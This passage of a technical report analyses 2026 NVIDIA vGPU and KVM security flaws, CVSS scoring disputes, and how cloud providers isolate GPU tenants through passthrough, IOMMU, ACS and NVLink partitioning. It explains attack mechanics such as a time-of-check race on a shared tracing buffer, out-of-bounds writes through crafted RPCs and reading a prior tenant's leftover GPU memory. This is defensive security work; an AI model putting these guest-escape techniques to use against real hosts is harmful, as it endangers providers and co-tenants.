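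NVIDIA has also rated the scope as "changed" for similar flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2024-0079* (2024) gives NVIDIA's vector for a flaw in the kernel part of its driver that let a guest user crash the host. The scope is changed, but the score is just 6.5 because the flaw affects only availability. In the May 2026 bulletin, NVIDIA also rated the scope as changed for CVE-2026-24187, a use after free in its Linux driver. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), that flaw also affects the Virtual GPU Manager and scores 8.8.

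FIRST's guide counts crossing the boundary between guest and host as a change of scope in itself. NVIDIA may instead be distinguishing between the kernel and ordinary processes. The guide separately counts a jump from a less privileged processor level to a more privileged one as a change of scope, but an attack on the plugin could end in a root process without reaching the kernel.

For CVE-2025-33220, "changed" is the better reading of scope, because NVIDIA names a malicious guest as the attacker and code execution as a possible result. The same is probably true of CVE-2026-24200, although NVIDIA has published too little to be sure. For CVE-2021-1098, NVIDIA's choice was fair if the guest could reuse only resources left over from its own session.

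The practical effect is smaller than the argument might suggest, because even with scope changed, none of these flaws reaches 9.0, the threshold for FIRST's "critical" category. Operators also install one update for a whole bulletin. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists seven flaws that affect the manager and gives the set a score of 8.8, taken from CVE-2026-24187. A provider using Tenable's scanner would therefore have seen the higher number anyway. In January, however, a provider that looked up CVE-2025-33220 would have seen only 7.8.

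Version 4.0 of CVSS drops the scope field. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for that version, analysts rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. This makes the assumption easier to see, but analysts can still get it wrong. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) scored CVE-2026-24201 under version 4.0 and recorded no harm to other systems, which leaves out the other tenants on the host.

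### What to read besides the score

Different vectors can give the same score, so a provider should look at the vector before the number. A flaw with low complexity and unchanged scope can score 7.8, and so can one with high complexity and changed scope. Scores republished by third parties can also be wrong. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026) showed 7.8 with low complexity, while the UAE Cyber Security Council and the official record both gave 7.0. A separate assessment from the US government's NVD may not arrive in time either. As of June 2026, NVD still had none for the January flaw.

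FIRST says that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to judge risk. Operators can replace individual fields with values that suit their own systems. For example, a provider that rents virtual machines to strangers can set the modified scope of CVE-2025-33220 to "changed", which gives an environmental score of 8.8 even if NVIDIA never revises its own score. High attack complexity also deserves less weight if a tenant can keep trying, for example because a failed attempt crashes only that tenant's manager process.

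CISA's ratings add information that CVSS does not record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-33220* (2026) shows that CISA knew of no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. CISA made the same judgement about CVE-2026-24200 and rated the impact of CVE-2026-24201 as partial. GCVE also lists a late May forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which gave CVE-2026-24201 about a 0.012% chance of being attacked over the following 30 days. This is some reassurance for an ordinary company but less for a cloud provider, because such forecasts depend on attacks that someone has noticed, and an escape inside a provider's host could easily go unseen.

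Who can run code on the host matters more than a one-point difference in severity score. After the May bulletin, OSG (2026), which coordinates a research computing grid, told administrators to prioritize shared GPU systems and those running untrusted or externally supplied work. Almost every vGPU host in a public cloud fits that description, so providers have good reason to treat any memory error that a guest can trigger in the manager as a possible escape, even one rated medium.

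The provider also has to check which releases are affected, preferably in NVIDIA's bulletin as well as the CVE record. NVIDIA announced that it would publish bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats from October 1, 2026, which should make the check easier to automate. Tenable notes that its scanner only reads the version number the software reports and does not test for the flaws, so a mistake in the list of affected versions could lead an operator to believe that a vulnerable system is safe.

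## The September 2026 bulletin and flaws in GPU firmware

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA published a security bulletin covering 114 CVEs, many times more than its previous one. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), from a Japanese security news site, attributes 98 of them to the display driver, NVIDIA's ordinary GPU driver for Windows and Linux. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), from a Hungarian hardware site, assigns the other 16 to vGPU. The CVE descriptions support this split, since they place exactly 16 of the September flaws listed by stack.watch in vGPU software.

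Some news sites presented the update as a fix for old graphics cards. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Delivers Massive Security Patch for Older Graphics Cards* (2026) describes a single Windows driver package for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations as fixing all 114 flaws. This can't be right, because two of the flaws are in software for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which those generations lack. Others are in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux hosts, which a Windows driver would not fix. Security NEXT notes that different systems are exposed to different flaws.

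### The 16 vGPU flaws by component

| Component | Out-of-bounds read | Out-of-bounds write | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel driver (10 flaws) | CVE-2026-47499, -47519, -47520, -47521, -47536, -47544 | CVE-2026-47495, -47541 | CVE-2026-47493 (missing authorization), -47539 (incorrect numeric conversion) |
| vGPU plugin on the host (2) | | CVE-2026-47496, -47503 | |
| GSP plugin and other firmware (3) | CVE-2026-47535 | CVE-2026-47498 | CVE-2026-47497 (data changed between check and use) |
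| Not named (1) | | | CVE-2026-47574 (incorrect transfer of a resource) |

Twelve of the 16 flaws are out-of-bounds memory reads or writes, the same kind of mistake NVIDIA was fixing in the plugin in 2020.

NVIDIA lists code execution as a possible result even for the seven out-of-bounds reads. Reading the wrong memory usually leaks data or crashes the program. It can do more harm if the program uses what it read as an address or a length, because an attacker who can place data in that memory can then influence what the program does next. A leak can also help an attacker exploit a different flaw, as it did when Qian used a leaked stack address in the 2021 escape.

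CVE-2026-47539 is an incorrect conversion between numeric types. NVIDIA has not described the conversion, but a common form of the mistake involves negative numbers. If a program accepts any count up to 16, a guest can send −1 and pass the check. If the program then stores the count in a 32-bit type that has no negative numbers, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. A programmer can prevent this by using one type throughout or by rejecting negative values before the conversion.

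The ten flaws in the kernel driver are potentially the most serious, because taking over that driver gives an attacker control of the host. However, NVIDIA names a guest as the attacker in only two of them, CVE-2026-47493 and CVE-2026-47499. Of the other eight descriptions, one mentions "a user" and seven mention "an attacker", who might be someone with an ordinary account on the host, which a cloud tenant would not normally have. Still, the manager exists to serve guests, so a provider would be unwise to assume that guests cannot trigger these flaws.

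The 98 display driver flaws also matter to a vGPU host, but less directly. In CVE-2026-47561, the driver fails to check the size of data sent through an ioctl system call, so an unprivileged program can make it write outside the bounds of kernel memory. A guest with a vGPU sends its ioctls to its own copy of the driver, so the flaw would normally expose only the guest's kernel. To trigger it on the host, a tenant would need the plugin to pass on a suitable request.

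Containers have less protection here because they share the host's driver. CVE-2026-47603 and CVE-2026-47604 let a local user read the state of another process's GPU command channel. If two tenants run containers on the same server, that process could belong to the other tenant. These two flaws support the advice to use virtual machines, though the bulletin also reveals flaws in the software that serves them.

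### A performance-state list with the wrong size

In CVE-2026-47503, a guest sends the plugin an RPC with invalid sizes for a list of performance states, which are preset levels of GPU speed and power use. The plugin uses these sizes without checking them and writes outside the memory set aside for the list.

NVIDIA's description refers to size parameters in the plural, so the message may contain more than one number describing the list. Several numbers are harder to check than one because they have to agree with each other. In an invented example, the plugin has room for 16 entries of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes in all, and a guest sends a message that gives the number of entries as 16 and the total size as 2,048 bytes. If the plugin checks only the number of entries, it copies all 2,048 bytes and writes 1,536 of them past the end of that space.

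Checking that the total size is below the 4,096-byte message limit would not help either. The plugin has to multiply 16 by 32 and reject the message because the result differs from the size given. Better still, it could ignore the guest's total and use only its own calculation.

The other plugin flaw, CVE-2026-47496, is also an out-of-bounds write that a guest can cause with a crafted RPC. NVIDIA has not named the RPC. It lists privilege escalation, data tampering and denial of service as possible results, but not code execution. It also left code execution off its list for a flaw used in Qian's escape.

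### Access to resources that belong to the host

CVE-2026-47493 is a flaw in the GPU kernel driver that may let a guest access the host's privileged GPU resources without authorization. NVIDIA has not identified the resources. They could be, for example, memory that the host reserves for its own records or a control that affects every guest on the GPU.

The kernel driver may have trusted a guest's request because it arrived through the plugin, which ran as root in the version that Qian studied. If so, the fix is to make the driver apply the guest's rights instead of the plugin's.

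It is not publicly known whether CVE-2026-47493 arose this way. But it belongs with the earlier flaws in which the host carried out a valid-looking request that it should have rejected, and it is at least as serious as most of them. An attacker with access to another guest's resources can harm that guest, and one with access to the host's resources may be able to change the settings that separate all the guests.

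### Guest messages that reach the GSP

Wang's proposed Linux patches suggested that the GSP plugin reads guests' messages, and NVIDIA's description of CVE-2026-47498 is clearer evidence that it does. According to NVIDIA, a guest can send the plugin a crafted RPC that makes it write out of bounds.

The description is almost the same as that of CVE-2026-47496, the flaw in the host plugin. The code still has to check each length after moving to the GPU, and NVIDIA's programmers missed a check both on the host and on the GPU.

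CVE-2026-47497 is in the GSP's tracing component, which records events as software runs so that engineers can find faults or measure performance. A guest can send crafted data through a shared buffer and cause improper memory access. stack.watch classifies the weakness as TOCTTOU ("time of check to time of use"), in which a value changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

NVIDIA has not published the layout of the tracing buffer. If it contained a number that told the firmware where to put the next event, an attack could go like this:

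1. The buffer has room for 64 events, and the guest writes 10 as the position of the next one.
2. The firmware reads the number and confirms that it is below 64.
3. The guest changes the number to 5,000.
4. The firmware reads the number again and writes the event at position 5,000, far outside the buffer.

The guest runs on the server's CPU and the firmware runs on the GPU, so the guest can keep changing the number while the firmware is running. Most attempts will probably miss the short interval between the two reads, but a failed attempt may do no visible harm, and the guest can try many times.

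As with the older plugin's messages, the remedy is to copy the number into private memory before checking it. However, a compiler may read the shared memory a second time instead of keeping the copy, because it normally assumes that nothing else is changing the memory. A reviewer who sees only one read in the source code could therefore miss a flaw in the compiled firmware. To prevent the second read, the programmer has to tell the compiler that another processor may be writing to the memory.

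A flaw in a tracing component can be as useful to an attacker as one in the memory allocation code if the component runs with the firmware's privileges and accepts data from guests. Tracing code may also get less scrutiny because it seems less important. Providers that don't need tracing would be safest leaving it out or turning it off for guests, if NVIDIA's software allows that.

The third entry in the firmware row, CVE-2026-47535, is an out-of-bounds read. NVIDIA does not say which part of the firmware it affects, and does not name a guest as the attacker. The display driver section of the bulletin lists at least one more firmware flaw, an uninitialized pointer (CVE-2026-47528). That firmware is probably the GSP's, in which case vGPU hosts may run the same code.

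### What control of the GSP would give an attacker

NVIDIA lists code execution as a possible result of both CVE-2026-47497 and CVE-2026-47498, but does not specify whether the attacker's code would run on the GSP or on the server's CPU. The difference matters to a provider, and can be roughly understood from what is known of the design.

An attacker with full control of the GSP could probably read and change other tenants' GPU memory, because the GSP's firmware manages every guest's share of the chip. For a company running AI models, that memory might hold the model's weights and its customers' data. Dividing the GPU with MIG would probably not help, because the attacker would control software that manages the partitions.

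An attacker who exploits the GSP plugin may not gain full control at first. If the firmware isolates each vGPU's task well, a guest that took over its own task would need another flaw to reach the tasks of other vGPUs. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strong this isolation is, because the firmware is closed-source.

A correctly configured IOMMU stops the GSP from reading the hypervisor's private memory, but the GSP can still reach the buffers that the host driver shares with the GPU. It is less clear whether the GSP can reach other guests' ordinary memory. The IOMMU can distinguish one virtual function's transfers from another's, but it cannot identify which part of the GPU started them. If the firmware can start a transfer under the identity of another guest's virtual function, the IOMMU will allow it into that guest's memory. In Wang's patches, one message to the firmware specifies whether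 a virtual function may start its own DMA transfers, so the firmware has at least some influence over them.

Control of the GSP does not by itself let an attacker run programs on the server's CPU, open the host's files or take over guests that use no GPU. To do so, they would also need to exploit the host, perhaps by sending its driver false replies. This is realistic because Lin and colleagues reached the host's kernel in a similar way, though without vGPU. The September bulletin listed fixes for ten flaws in the manager's kernel code. If a false reply from the GSP could trigger one of them, an unpatched host would have had both flaws needed for an escape. It is unclear from NVIDIA's short descriptions whether this was possible.

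An attacker in the GSP would probably be hard to notice, because server security tools usually watch the CPU's processes and files. But the attacker might be fairly easy to remove. The host driver loads the GSP's firmware when it starts the GPU, so fully resetting the GPU and loading a fresh copy of the firmware should remove an attacker who had changed only the running firmware.

Denial of service takes much less skill than any of this. All the guests on a GPU depend on the same firmware, so a bad write that crashes it could stop them all. The host's driver would then wait for replies, for up to about two minutes in Wang's draft code.

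Moving work to the GSP therefore protects the host more than it protects the tenants sharing the GPU, because the firmware has more direct access to data in GPU memory than the host process had.

### The rating of CVE-2026-47574

CVE-2026-47574 affects the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux. HardverFokusz.hu scores it 9.9 (critical), which would put it at the top of the bulletin, while stack.watch scores it 7.8 (high), level with most of the other flaws.

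NVIDIA almost certainly rated it critical. Security NEXT reports a critical flaw in the vGPU software and lists this CVE number among the article's keywords. Gizchina counts 76 high and 37 medium flaws, which is consistent with one critical flaw among the 114. The score of 9.9 is less certain than the rating because only HardverFokusz.hu reports it.

The stack.watch score for CVE-2026-47574 probably comes from a different assessment. secualive.jp's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける認証の欠如に関する脆弱性* (2026), an entry in a Japanese vulnerability database, lists a typical NVIDIA driver flaw with a score of 7.8, based on the same metric values as the January flaw in the manager, including unchanged scope. On stack.watch, 14 of the 16 vGPU flaws also score 7.8. Someone may have applied the usual values to CVE-2026-47574 as well.

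At least one other score seems to differ from NVIDIA's. Security NEXT counts 63 high and 35 medium flaws in the display driver. Subtracting these from Gizchina's totals leaves 13 high and 2 medium flaws for vGPU, besides the critical one, but stack.watch lists the same 15 flaws as 14 high and 1 medium.

Such differences are common. Tenable scored the May flaw CVE-2026-24201 at 7.1, but NVIDIA's own ratings, recorded by GCVE (2026), work out to 5.8. Tenable rated the attack as easy and the possible loss of confidentiality as high, while NVIDIA rated the attack as difficult and the loss as low. When scores differ, operators should give NVIDIA's more weight unless they have reason to think the company has misjudged its own software.

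If 9.9 is correct and NVIDIA used version 3.1 of CVSS, the company must have rated the scope as "changed" and the attack vector as "network", neither of which it did for the January and May flaws in the manager. A local flaw cannot score above 9.3, even with the worst value in every other field. FIRST used the same two values in its example of an escape from a VMware guest.

Changed scope is expected for an attack that crosses from a guest to the host. The network rating is more surprising, because a guest normally sends requests to the manager through shared memory or the GPU. The flaw may involve moving a running guest to another server, when the new host receives saved state over a network. But this is a guess, and NVIDIA's description doesn't name a component or operation.

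The type of weakness, "incorrect resource transfer between spheres", is almost as vague. A sphere is everything that one party may control, such as the contents of a guest. The weakness occurs when software passes something from one sphere to another in a way that gives the recipient, or the previous owner, more control than the programmer intended. For example, a host might give a guest a block of memory while still using part of it for its own records. Without more detail, an operator can do little except install the fix, and should do so on the schedule for critical flaws.

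### Why the count rose

stack.watch counts 64 flaws in the Virtual GPU Manager for 2026, up from 4 in 2025. Its earlier totals left out flaws filed under other product names, and the new one has the opposite problem. At least 34 of the 64 are flaws that NVIDIA describes as belonging to the display driver, and five of those affect only its Windows version.

The confusion begins in the CVE records. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-24187 describes a flaw in the Linux display driver but lists the Virtual GPU Manager as an affected product, so a tracker can reasonably count it under either name. GCVE lists CVE-2025-23284, a stack overflow in the manager, under "GPU Display Drivers". In 2024, NVIDIA sometimes used a joint label. GCVE (2024) lists the product affected by CVE-2024-0107 as "GPU Display Driver, vGPU Software", although the flaw is in the user-mode part of the Windows driver.

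Some of this overlap is real, because a vGPU host runs a version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and can share its flaws. A count of all flaws that affect the host measures something different from a count of flaws in the code that serves guests. Both counts are useful, but stack.watch's yearly totals switch between them as NVIDIA's labels change.

NVIDIA's bulletins are easier to compare, and they also show a large rise. The October 2025 display driver bulletin had 6 CVEs. For May 2026, Cybersecurity Help counts 15, while TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14. The September total of 114 is about eight times either May count.

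The rise does not seem to be specific to vGPU. NVIDIA described at least two of the flaws in the May bulletin as vGPU flaws, or about 13%, and the 16 vGPU flaws in the September bulletin make up 14%. The May figure is too small for a careful comparison, but vGPU's share should have grown if vGPU had suddenly become much worse than the rest of the driver, or if researchers had turned their attention mainly to it.

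Security NEXT, HardverFokusz.hu and Gizchina give no reason for the increase. The way NVIDIA assigns CVE numbers probably contributed to it. Five of the out-of-bounds reads in the manager's kernel code have separate CVEs but identical descriptions. In 2022, NVIDIA used one number, CVE-2022-28182, for three of Bania's shader findings. If it had grouped the September flaws in the same way, the total would have been lower.

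The five identical descriptions are also consistent with a systematic search, in which someone finds one missing check and then looks for the same mistake in similar code. Such a search makes the next bulletin look alarming, even though the software is safer once customers install the fixes. Alternatively, new features may have introduced many new mistakes. Knowing when each flaw entered the code and who found it would help distinguish these explanations.

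NVIDIA was already publishing nearly two CVEs a day before September. In mid-2026, GCVE counted 326 records from the previous 180 days across all the company's products. A provider needs a reliable way to pick out the few flaws that a guest can trigger. Product labels aren't enough, because a search for "vGPU" would miss a display driver flaw that also affects the host. Searching the descriptions for the word "guest" would find only 6 of the 16 vGPU flaws and would miss CVE-2026-47574.

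## Giving a whole GPU to one virtual machine

A provider can avoid nearly all the flaws in NVIDIA's vGPU software by not installing it. If the provider assigns each whole GPU in a server to a single guest, the host does not need the Virtual GPU Manager, according to NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through*. But this arrangement, called passthrough, gives a tenant direct control of the GPU. The provider has to isolate the GPU from the rest of the server and make it safe before the next customer uses it.

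### How the host hands over the GPU

On Linux with KVM, the handover has four steps:

1. The host lets go of the GPU. On a server with vGPU software, NVIDIA's kernel driver holds each GPU. The operator stops every program that uses the GPU, including monitoring tools, turns off any virtual functions, and detaches the GPU from the driver.
2. VFIO takes over. The operator attaches the GPU to vfio-pci, a general-purpose driver through which QEMU can open the device for a guest.
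3. The kernel fills in the IOMMU's table. QEMU tells VFIO which memory belongs to the guest, and the kernel enters only those pages in the table for this GPU. The table also translates addresses, because the guest's driver will give the GPU addresses as the guest knows them.
4. The guest starts, finds the GPU and loads NVIDIA's driver, which sets up the chip much as it would on an ordinary computer. On newer GPUs this includes loading the GSP's firmware.

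Hyper-V's version, Discrete Device Assignment, similarly dismounts the GPU from the host before assigning it to a guest.

From then on, NVIDIA's driver for that GPU runs only in the guest, and much of the software that a vGPU depends on drops out of the trusted computing base:

| Component | Guest with a vGPU | Guest with a whole GPU |
|---|---|---|
| vGPU plugin and its host process | Handle the guest's requests | Not needed |
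| NVIDIA's kernel driver | A copy on the host and another in the guest | Only the guest's copy |
| GSP plugin, on newer GPUs | Handles requests from all the guests on the GPU | Not needed |
| Other GSP firmware | Serves several guests at once | Serves one guest at a time |
| KVM, QEMU and VFIO | Needed | Needed |
| IOMMU | Confines each guest's DMA if the GPU has virtual functions | Main barrier between the GPU and the host |

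Moving the driver into the guest also weakens Lin and colleagues' attack, which used bit flips in GPU memory to reach the host's kernel despite the IOMMU. The host's driver used values from the GPU as copy sizes, loop limits and array positions without checking them. With passthrough, this driver code runs in the guest, so a tenant who repeated the attack would compromise the guest's kernel, which they already control.

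A server that mixes the two methods loses much of this benefit. NVIDIA lets an operator use some GPUs for vGPU and pass others through, although one GPU cannot do both at once. The Virtual GPU Manager still runs on the host of a mixed server, and a vGPU tenant who escaped through it could also reach the passthrough guests. A provider has to keep vGPU and passthrough customers on separate servers to get the full benefit.

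### Where the IOMMU can fail

The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page treats DMA as by far the most critical part of device access to secure, so isolation depends heavily on the IOMMU. *IOTLB-SC* (2022), a paper on information leaks through the IOMMU, reviews earlier attacks that bypassed it. The paper attributes them all to bad configuration or software flaws, and reports no known attack that the IOMMU hardware alone made possible. This is encouraging for a provider that configures its servers carefully, but the configuration can go wrong in several ways.

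The worst configuration has no IOMMU protection. VFIO has a mode that allows this, and the kernel setting that enables it has "unsafe" in its name. In this mode, a tenant could program the GPU to read or overwrite any memory on the server. The mode may be acceptable for a company's own trusted program, but never for an outside tenant's virtual machine.

A less obvious weakness is a PCIe feature called address translation services (ATS), which lets a device look up address translations in advance and keep them. The device then marks its requests as already translated, and the IOMMU lets them through. *IOTLB-SC* describes how a malicious device can put this mark on any request to avoid the checks. A GPU might do this if an attacker controls its firmware. Leaving ATS off is safer for devices that tenants control, unless a workload needs it.

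The IOMMU also works only on whole pages of memory, typically 4,096 bytes each. If a host driver shares a 200-byte buffer with a device, the device can read whatever else is on that page. Passthrough mostly avoids this problem because the pages in the GPU's table all belong to the guest using the GPU.

#### Devices that the IOMMU cannot tell apart

An IOMMU can apply separate rules to two devices only if their traffic reaches it separately, and the server's wiring may prevent this. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups, which the system can isolate from everything outside the group, though perhaps not the devices within a group from each other.

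In an example from the kernel documentation, two devices sit behind an older type of bridge that makes all their traffic appear to come from the bridge itself, so Linux puts both devices in one group. VFIO gives a guest access to either device only after the host's ordinary drivers have released both. Without this rule, a guest could have one device while the host used the other, and the IOMMU would apply the same table to both.

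Graphics cards often contain more than one device. For certain Quadro cards, NVIDIA tells Hyper-V operators to pass through the card's audio device along with the GPU. If two GPUs share an IOMMU group, an operator might override the grouping to assign them to different customers. The override changes only how Linux groups the devices, so the GPUs could still interfere with each other.

#### Traffic that never reaches the IOMMU

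Large GPU servers often connect several GPUs to the processor through a PCIe switch. Suppose Alice's guest and Bob's guest each have a GPU on the same switch, and Alice programs hers to write to an address that belongs to Bob's GPU. If the switch recognizes the address, it may deliver the data directly, without sending it up to the IOMMU. The IOMMU then can't block the write, even if its table for Alice's GPU is correct.

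The safeguard is Access Control Services (ACS), a PCIe feature that can make a switch send such traffic upward for checking. According to the kernel documentation, bridges without ACS are one reason Linux has to group devices together. But ACS may also remove the direct path between two GPUs that belong to the same tenant, which slows programs that split their work between them. An operator who turns ACS off for speed should give all the GPUs on that switch to one tenant.

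### Registers that the guest can change

With passthrough, as with vGPU, the host must filter a guest's changes to the registers in the GPU's PCI configuration space, because some changes could disturb the whole server. The filtering code is much smaller than the Virtual GPU Manager, but it also runs on the host and may handle input from a hostile tenant.

In 2015 the developers of the Xen hypervisor disclosed a flaw in this kind of code, CVE-2015-2756. QEMU let a guest turn off a passed-through device's response to memory accesses. If the guest then tried to access the device, some servers treated the resulting error as fatal and the whole host crashed. The fix stopped guests from changing the bits that control this response.

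The guest accesses most of the GPU's other registers directly, which makes passthrough fast. *CAPIO* (2025), a paper on giving programs direct access to devices, points out that the hardware cannot restrict individual registers within a region it has opened. If a page contains 100 harmless registers and one dangerous one, the host can either open the whole page or keep it closed and have software inspect every access, which is slow. In practice, a provider relies heavily on NVIDIA not to have put anything dangerous within the guest's reach.

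### What one tenant can leave for the next

Di Pietro and Lombardi distinguish a "parallel" attacker, who uses a GPU at the same time as the victim, from a "serial" one, who uses it before or after. Passthrough keeps parallel attackers off the GPU but does not by itself stop serial ones.

*Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) reports the main experiment on this. In its cloud scenario, a victim shuts down a virtual machine and the attacker then starts one that receives the same card. The server stays on throughout, so the card never loses power and its memory keeps the victim's data. The attacker can read that data without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor.

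Making sense of the contents took more work, because nothing in the memory marks where an image begins or how wide it is. Zhou and colleagues estimated the width from a repeating pattern in the data. The pattern arises because neighbouring rows of an image tend to look alike, and the length of each cycle ideally equals the image's width. On ordinary computers, they recovered parts of web pages and address bars from Chrome and text from documents open in Adobe Reader, and they report that the method also worked on virtualized platforms.

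The cards in this study are old, and newer drivers or hardware may clear memory that older ones did not. But a GPU normally stays powered when a guest stops, so a provider has to make sure that something erases the memory. VFIO can trigger a device reset, but a reset that returns the control registers to their starting values does not necessarily wipe tens of gigabytes of memory. A provider should test each GPU model by writing a known pattern to its memory in one guest and looking for it in the next.

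It would be safer for the provider to pass the GPU through to a small disposable virtual machine, and do the wiping and health checks there, than to wipe it from the host. Wiping from the host, the more obvious method, means reattaching the GPU to NVIDIA's driver there and running a program that overwrites the memory. This briefly brings back the driver that passthrough had removed from the host, and connects it to a GPU that a hostile tenant may have just tampered with. If the GPU returned false values, the driver might accept them, as it did in the attack by Lin and colleagues.

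#### Altered firmware

Wiping memory does not remove changes to firmware in a device's permanent storage. The security company Eclypsium tested this in 2019 by renting a whole physical server from IBM's cloud. Its researchers made a harmless change to the firmware of the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, IBM's cleaning process had removed a user account they had added but had left the altered firmware in place.

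The test did not involve a GPU, and the same attack should be harder on one. Recent NVIDIA GPUs check a digital signature on much of their firmware, which should stop tenants from installing their own. GSP firmware is also temporary, because the driver reloads it after a full reset. A tenant could still exploit a flaw in the signature check, or install an old version that has a valid signature and a known weakness.

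Altered firmware would threaten the next tenant more than the host. The IOMMU would still keep the GPU out of the host's memory, but passthrough requires it to give the GPU access to the new guest's memory. The host would be most at risk when the server restarts. According to *IOTLB-SC*, a malicious device can add its own entries to the IOMMU's table before the server's startup firmware turns on the IOMMU. Providers can reduce both risks by checking or reinstalling the card's permanent firmware between tenants, and by using servers that block DMA from the moment they start.

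### Servers with linked GPUs

Many AI models are too large for one GPU, so NVIDIA joins GPUs with a fast direct connection called NVLink. Data on NVLink goes from one GPU to another without passing through the server's IOMMU. If two tenants had GPUs with a working link between them, the IOMMU could not isolate the tenants from each other.

NVIDIA's rule is that directly linked GPUs must all be assigned to the same virtual machine. This is easy to follow on servers where physical bridges join the cards, because the bridges determine which GPUs form a pair, as Denneman (2026) explains in *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement*. NVIDIA's HGX servers are more complicated because they connect eight GPUs through NVSwitch chips, so any GPU could reach any other. Software has to decide which GPUs may communicate when such a server is divided among customers.

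That software is Fabric Manager, which NVIDIA's user guide (2025) describes as a privileged process that sets up the links and monitors them for errors. It groups the GPUs into partitions, and only GPUs in the same partition may exchange data over NVLink. On servers with B200 GPUs, a second service called NVLink Subnet Manager writes the switches' routing tables, while Fabric Manager handles the GPUs' side and the partitions. Both services must work correctly to keep the partitions isolated from each other. NVIDIA adapted NVLink Subnet Manager from its InfiniBand network switches.

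Where Fabric Manager runs depends on how the provider divides the server. If one guest has all eight GPUs and the switches, Fabric Manager can run inside that guest, and a flaw in it endangers nobody else. If several guests share the server, NVIDIA's "shared NVSwitch" model runs Fabric Manager in a separate, privileged virtual machine called the service VM. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)*, a guide for users of that cloud platform, describes one service VM on each host. The host passes the switches through to the service VM and only GPUs to customers' guests, which cannot see the switches.

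Running Fabric Manager in a service VM is sensible because an attacker who broke into it would gain access to a virtual machine rather than the host's kernel. With control of the switches, however, the attacker might still be able to connect one customer's GPUs to another's, so the service VM belongs in the trusted computing base even though it isn't part of the hypervisor.

No published flaw in Fabric Manager seems comparable to those in the Virtual GPU Manager. Fabric Manager also has a smaller attack surface, since tenants do not normally send it requests. But eight-GPU servers are expensive and few independent researchers have one to test, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the software is secure.

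Some of the isolation code may come from the provider rather than NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, a provider that wants to split an NVSwitch server between two guests with four GPUs each has to partition the switches and write its own programs to control Fabric Manager. If such a program activated a new customer's partition before shutting down the previous one, it could leave a link open between two tenants, and the mistake would never appear in an NVIDIA bulletin.

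On B200 systems, the host reaches the switches through a bridge device that appears as several PCI functions. Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager use the "limited" functions to set up routes, while the "full capabilities" functions can reset switches and turn links on and off. If a provider gives tenants subsets of the GPUs and switches, its hypervisor has to work out which functions belong together. Assigning a tenant the wrong function could give that tenant control over links that other tenants use.

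Even with the switches set correctly, each tenant controls the GPU at one end of every link. A provider that needs a link to stay off may therefore have to filter the guest's access to the registers that control it, which is awkward because individual registers lack protection. Renting out the server as a single unit is much simpler, and customers who train large models often want that anyway.

### A flaw in the hypervisor itself

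All these precautions assume that the hypervisor works. In November 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security, showed that a guest could bypass it without using a GPU. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers rented a virtual machine from DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from inside it. On a shared server, that memory can include data from other customers' virtual machines.

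CVE-2026-99312 is in the part of KVM that supports nested virtualization, in which a guest runs guests of its own. For each virtual CPU, KVM keeps a pointer that the processor uses to find the table that confines the guest. While an inner guest runs, the pointer leads to a different table, and KVM has to restore the outer guest's pointer when the inner guest stops. On AMD processors, KVM skipped this step if a reset signal called INIT stopped the inner guest, which left the pointer aimed at a page of memory that the kernel had already freed.

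The kernel could then give that page to the outer guest as ordinary memory. The processor would treat whatever the guest wrote there as part of the translation table, which only the hypervisor is supposed to edit. The fix makes KVM reset this state on every INIT.

The researchers only read memory on DigitalOcean's server. They tested writing to memory on their own AMD server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. That was enough to show how serious the flaw was, because an attacker who can write anywhere in the kernel's memory can generally take over the host.

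A security patch had introduced the mistake in 2022. KVM's developers were fixing another flaw in nested virtualization, CVE-2022-3344, but the researchers say the patch did not account for this pointer. The error stayed in the kernel for almost four years, even though KVM is open source and among the most closely studied hypervisors.

The severity scores for this flaw vary as widely as those for NVIDIA's flaws. The Linux kernel's CVE team gave it 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's preliminary score was 5.6. The Hacker News reports that Red Hat counted only denial of service as a possible result, which is hard to reconcile with the flaw making 127 gigabytes of memory readable.

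The flaw affects only hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualization turned on. Many providers that Terra surveyed had the feature off, but KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* cites the kernel's CVE team as saying that KVM turns it on by default on AMD, so an operator who has never changed the setting may be exposed. KBY Technologies lists fixes in Linux 6.12.118, 6.18.64 and 7.3.5, and reports that Debian's stable releases still lacked one on November 21, three days after the researchers published their analysis. Turning off nested virtualization blocks the attack on hosts without a fix.

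Two other KVM escapes from 2026 also depend on nested virtualization. *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) describes a use-after-free, CVE-2026-53359, that affects both Intel and AMD hosts, and names Google's and Amazon's clouds among those that such a flaw could threaten. A month later, The Hacker News (2026) reported on Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561, which let Kim run commands on the host as root. To use Zapscape, an attacker needs control of the guest's kernel, which a cloud tenant usually has.

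Providers with GPU servers therefore have a good reason to turn off nested virtualization wherever customers don't need it. But some customers do, such as those who want to run Kata Containers inside a rented virtual machine, because Kata creates more virtual machines inside that one. The isolation between their workloads would depend on the same code that allowed guests to escape in all three cases.

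### The price of a smaller attack surface

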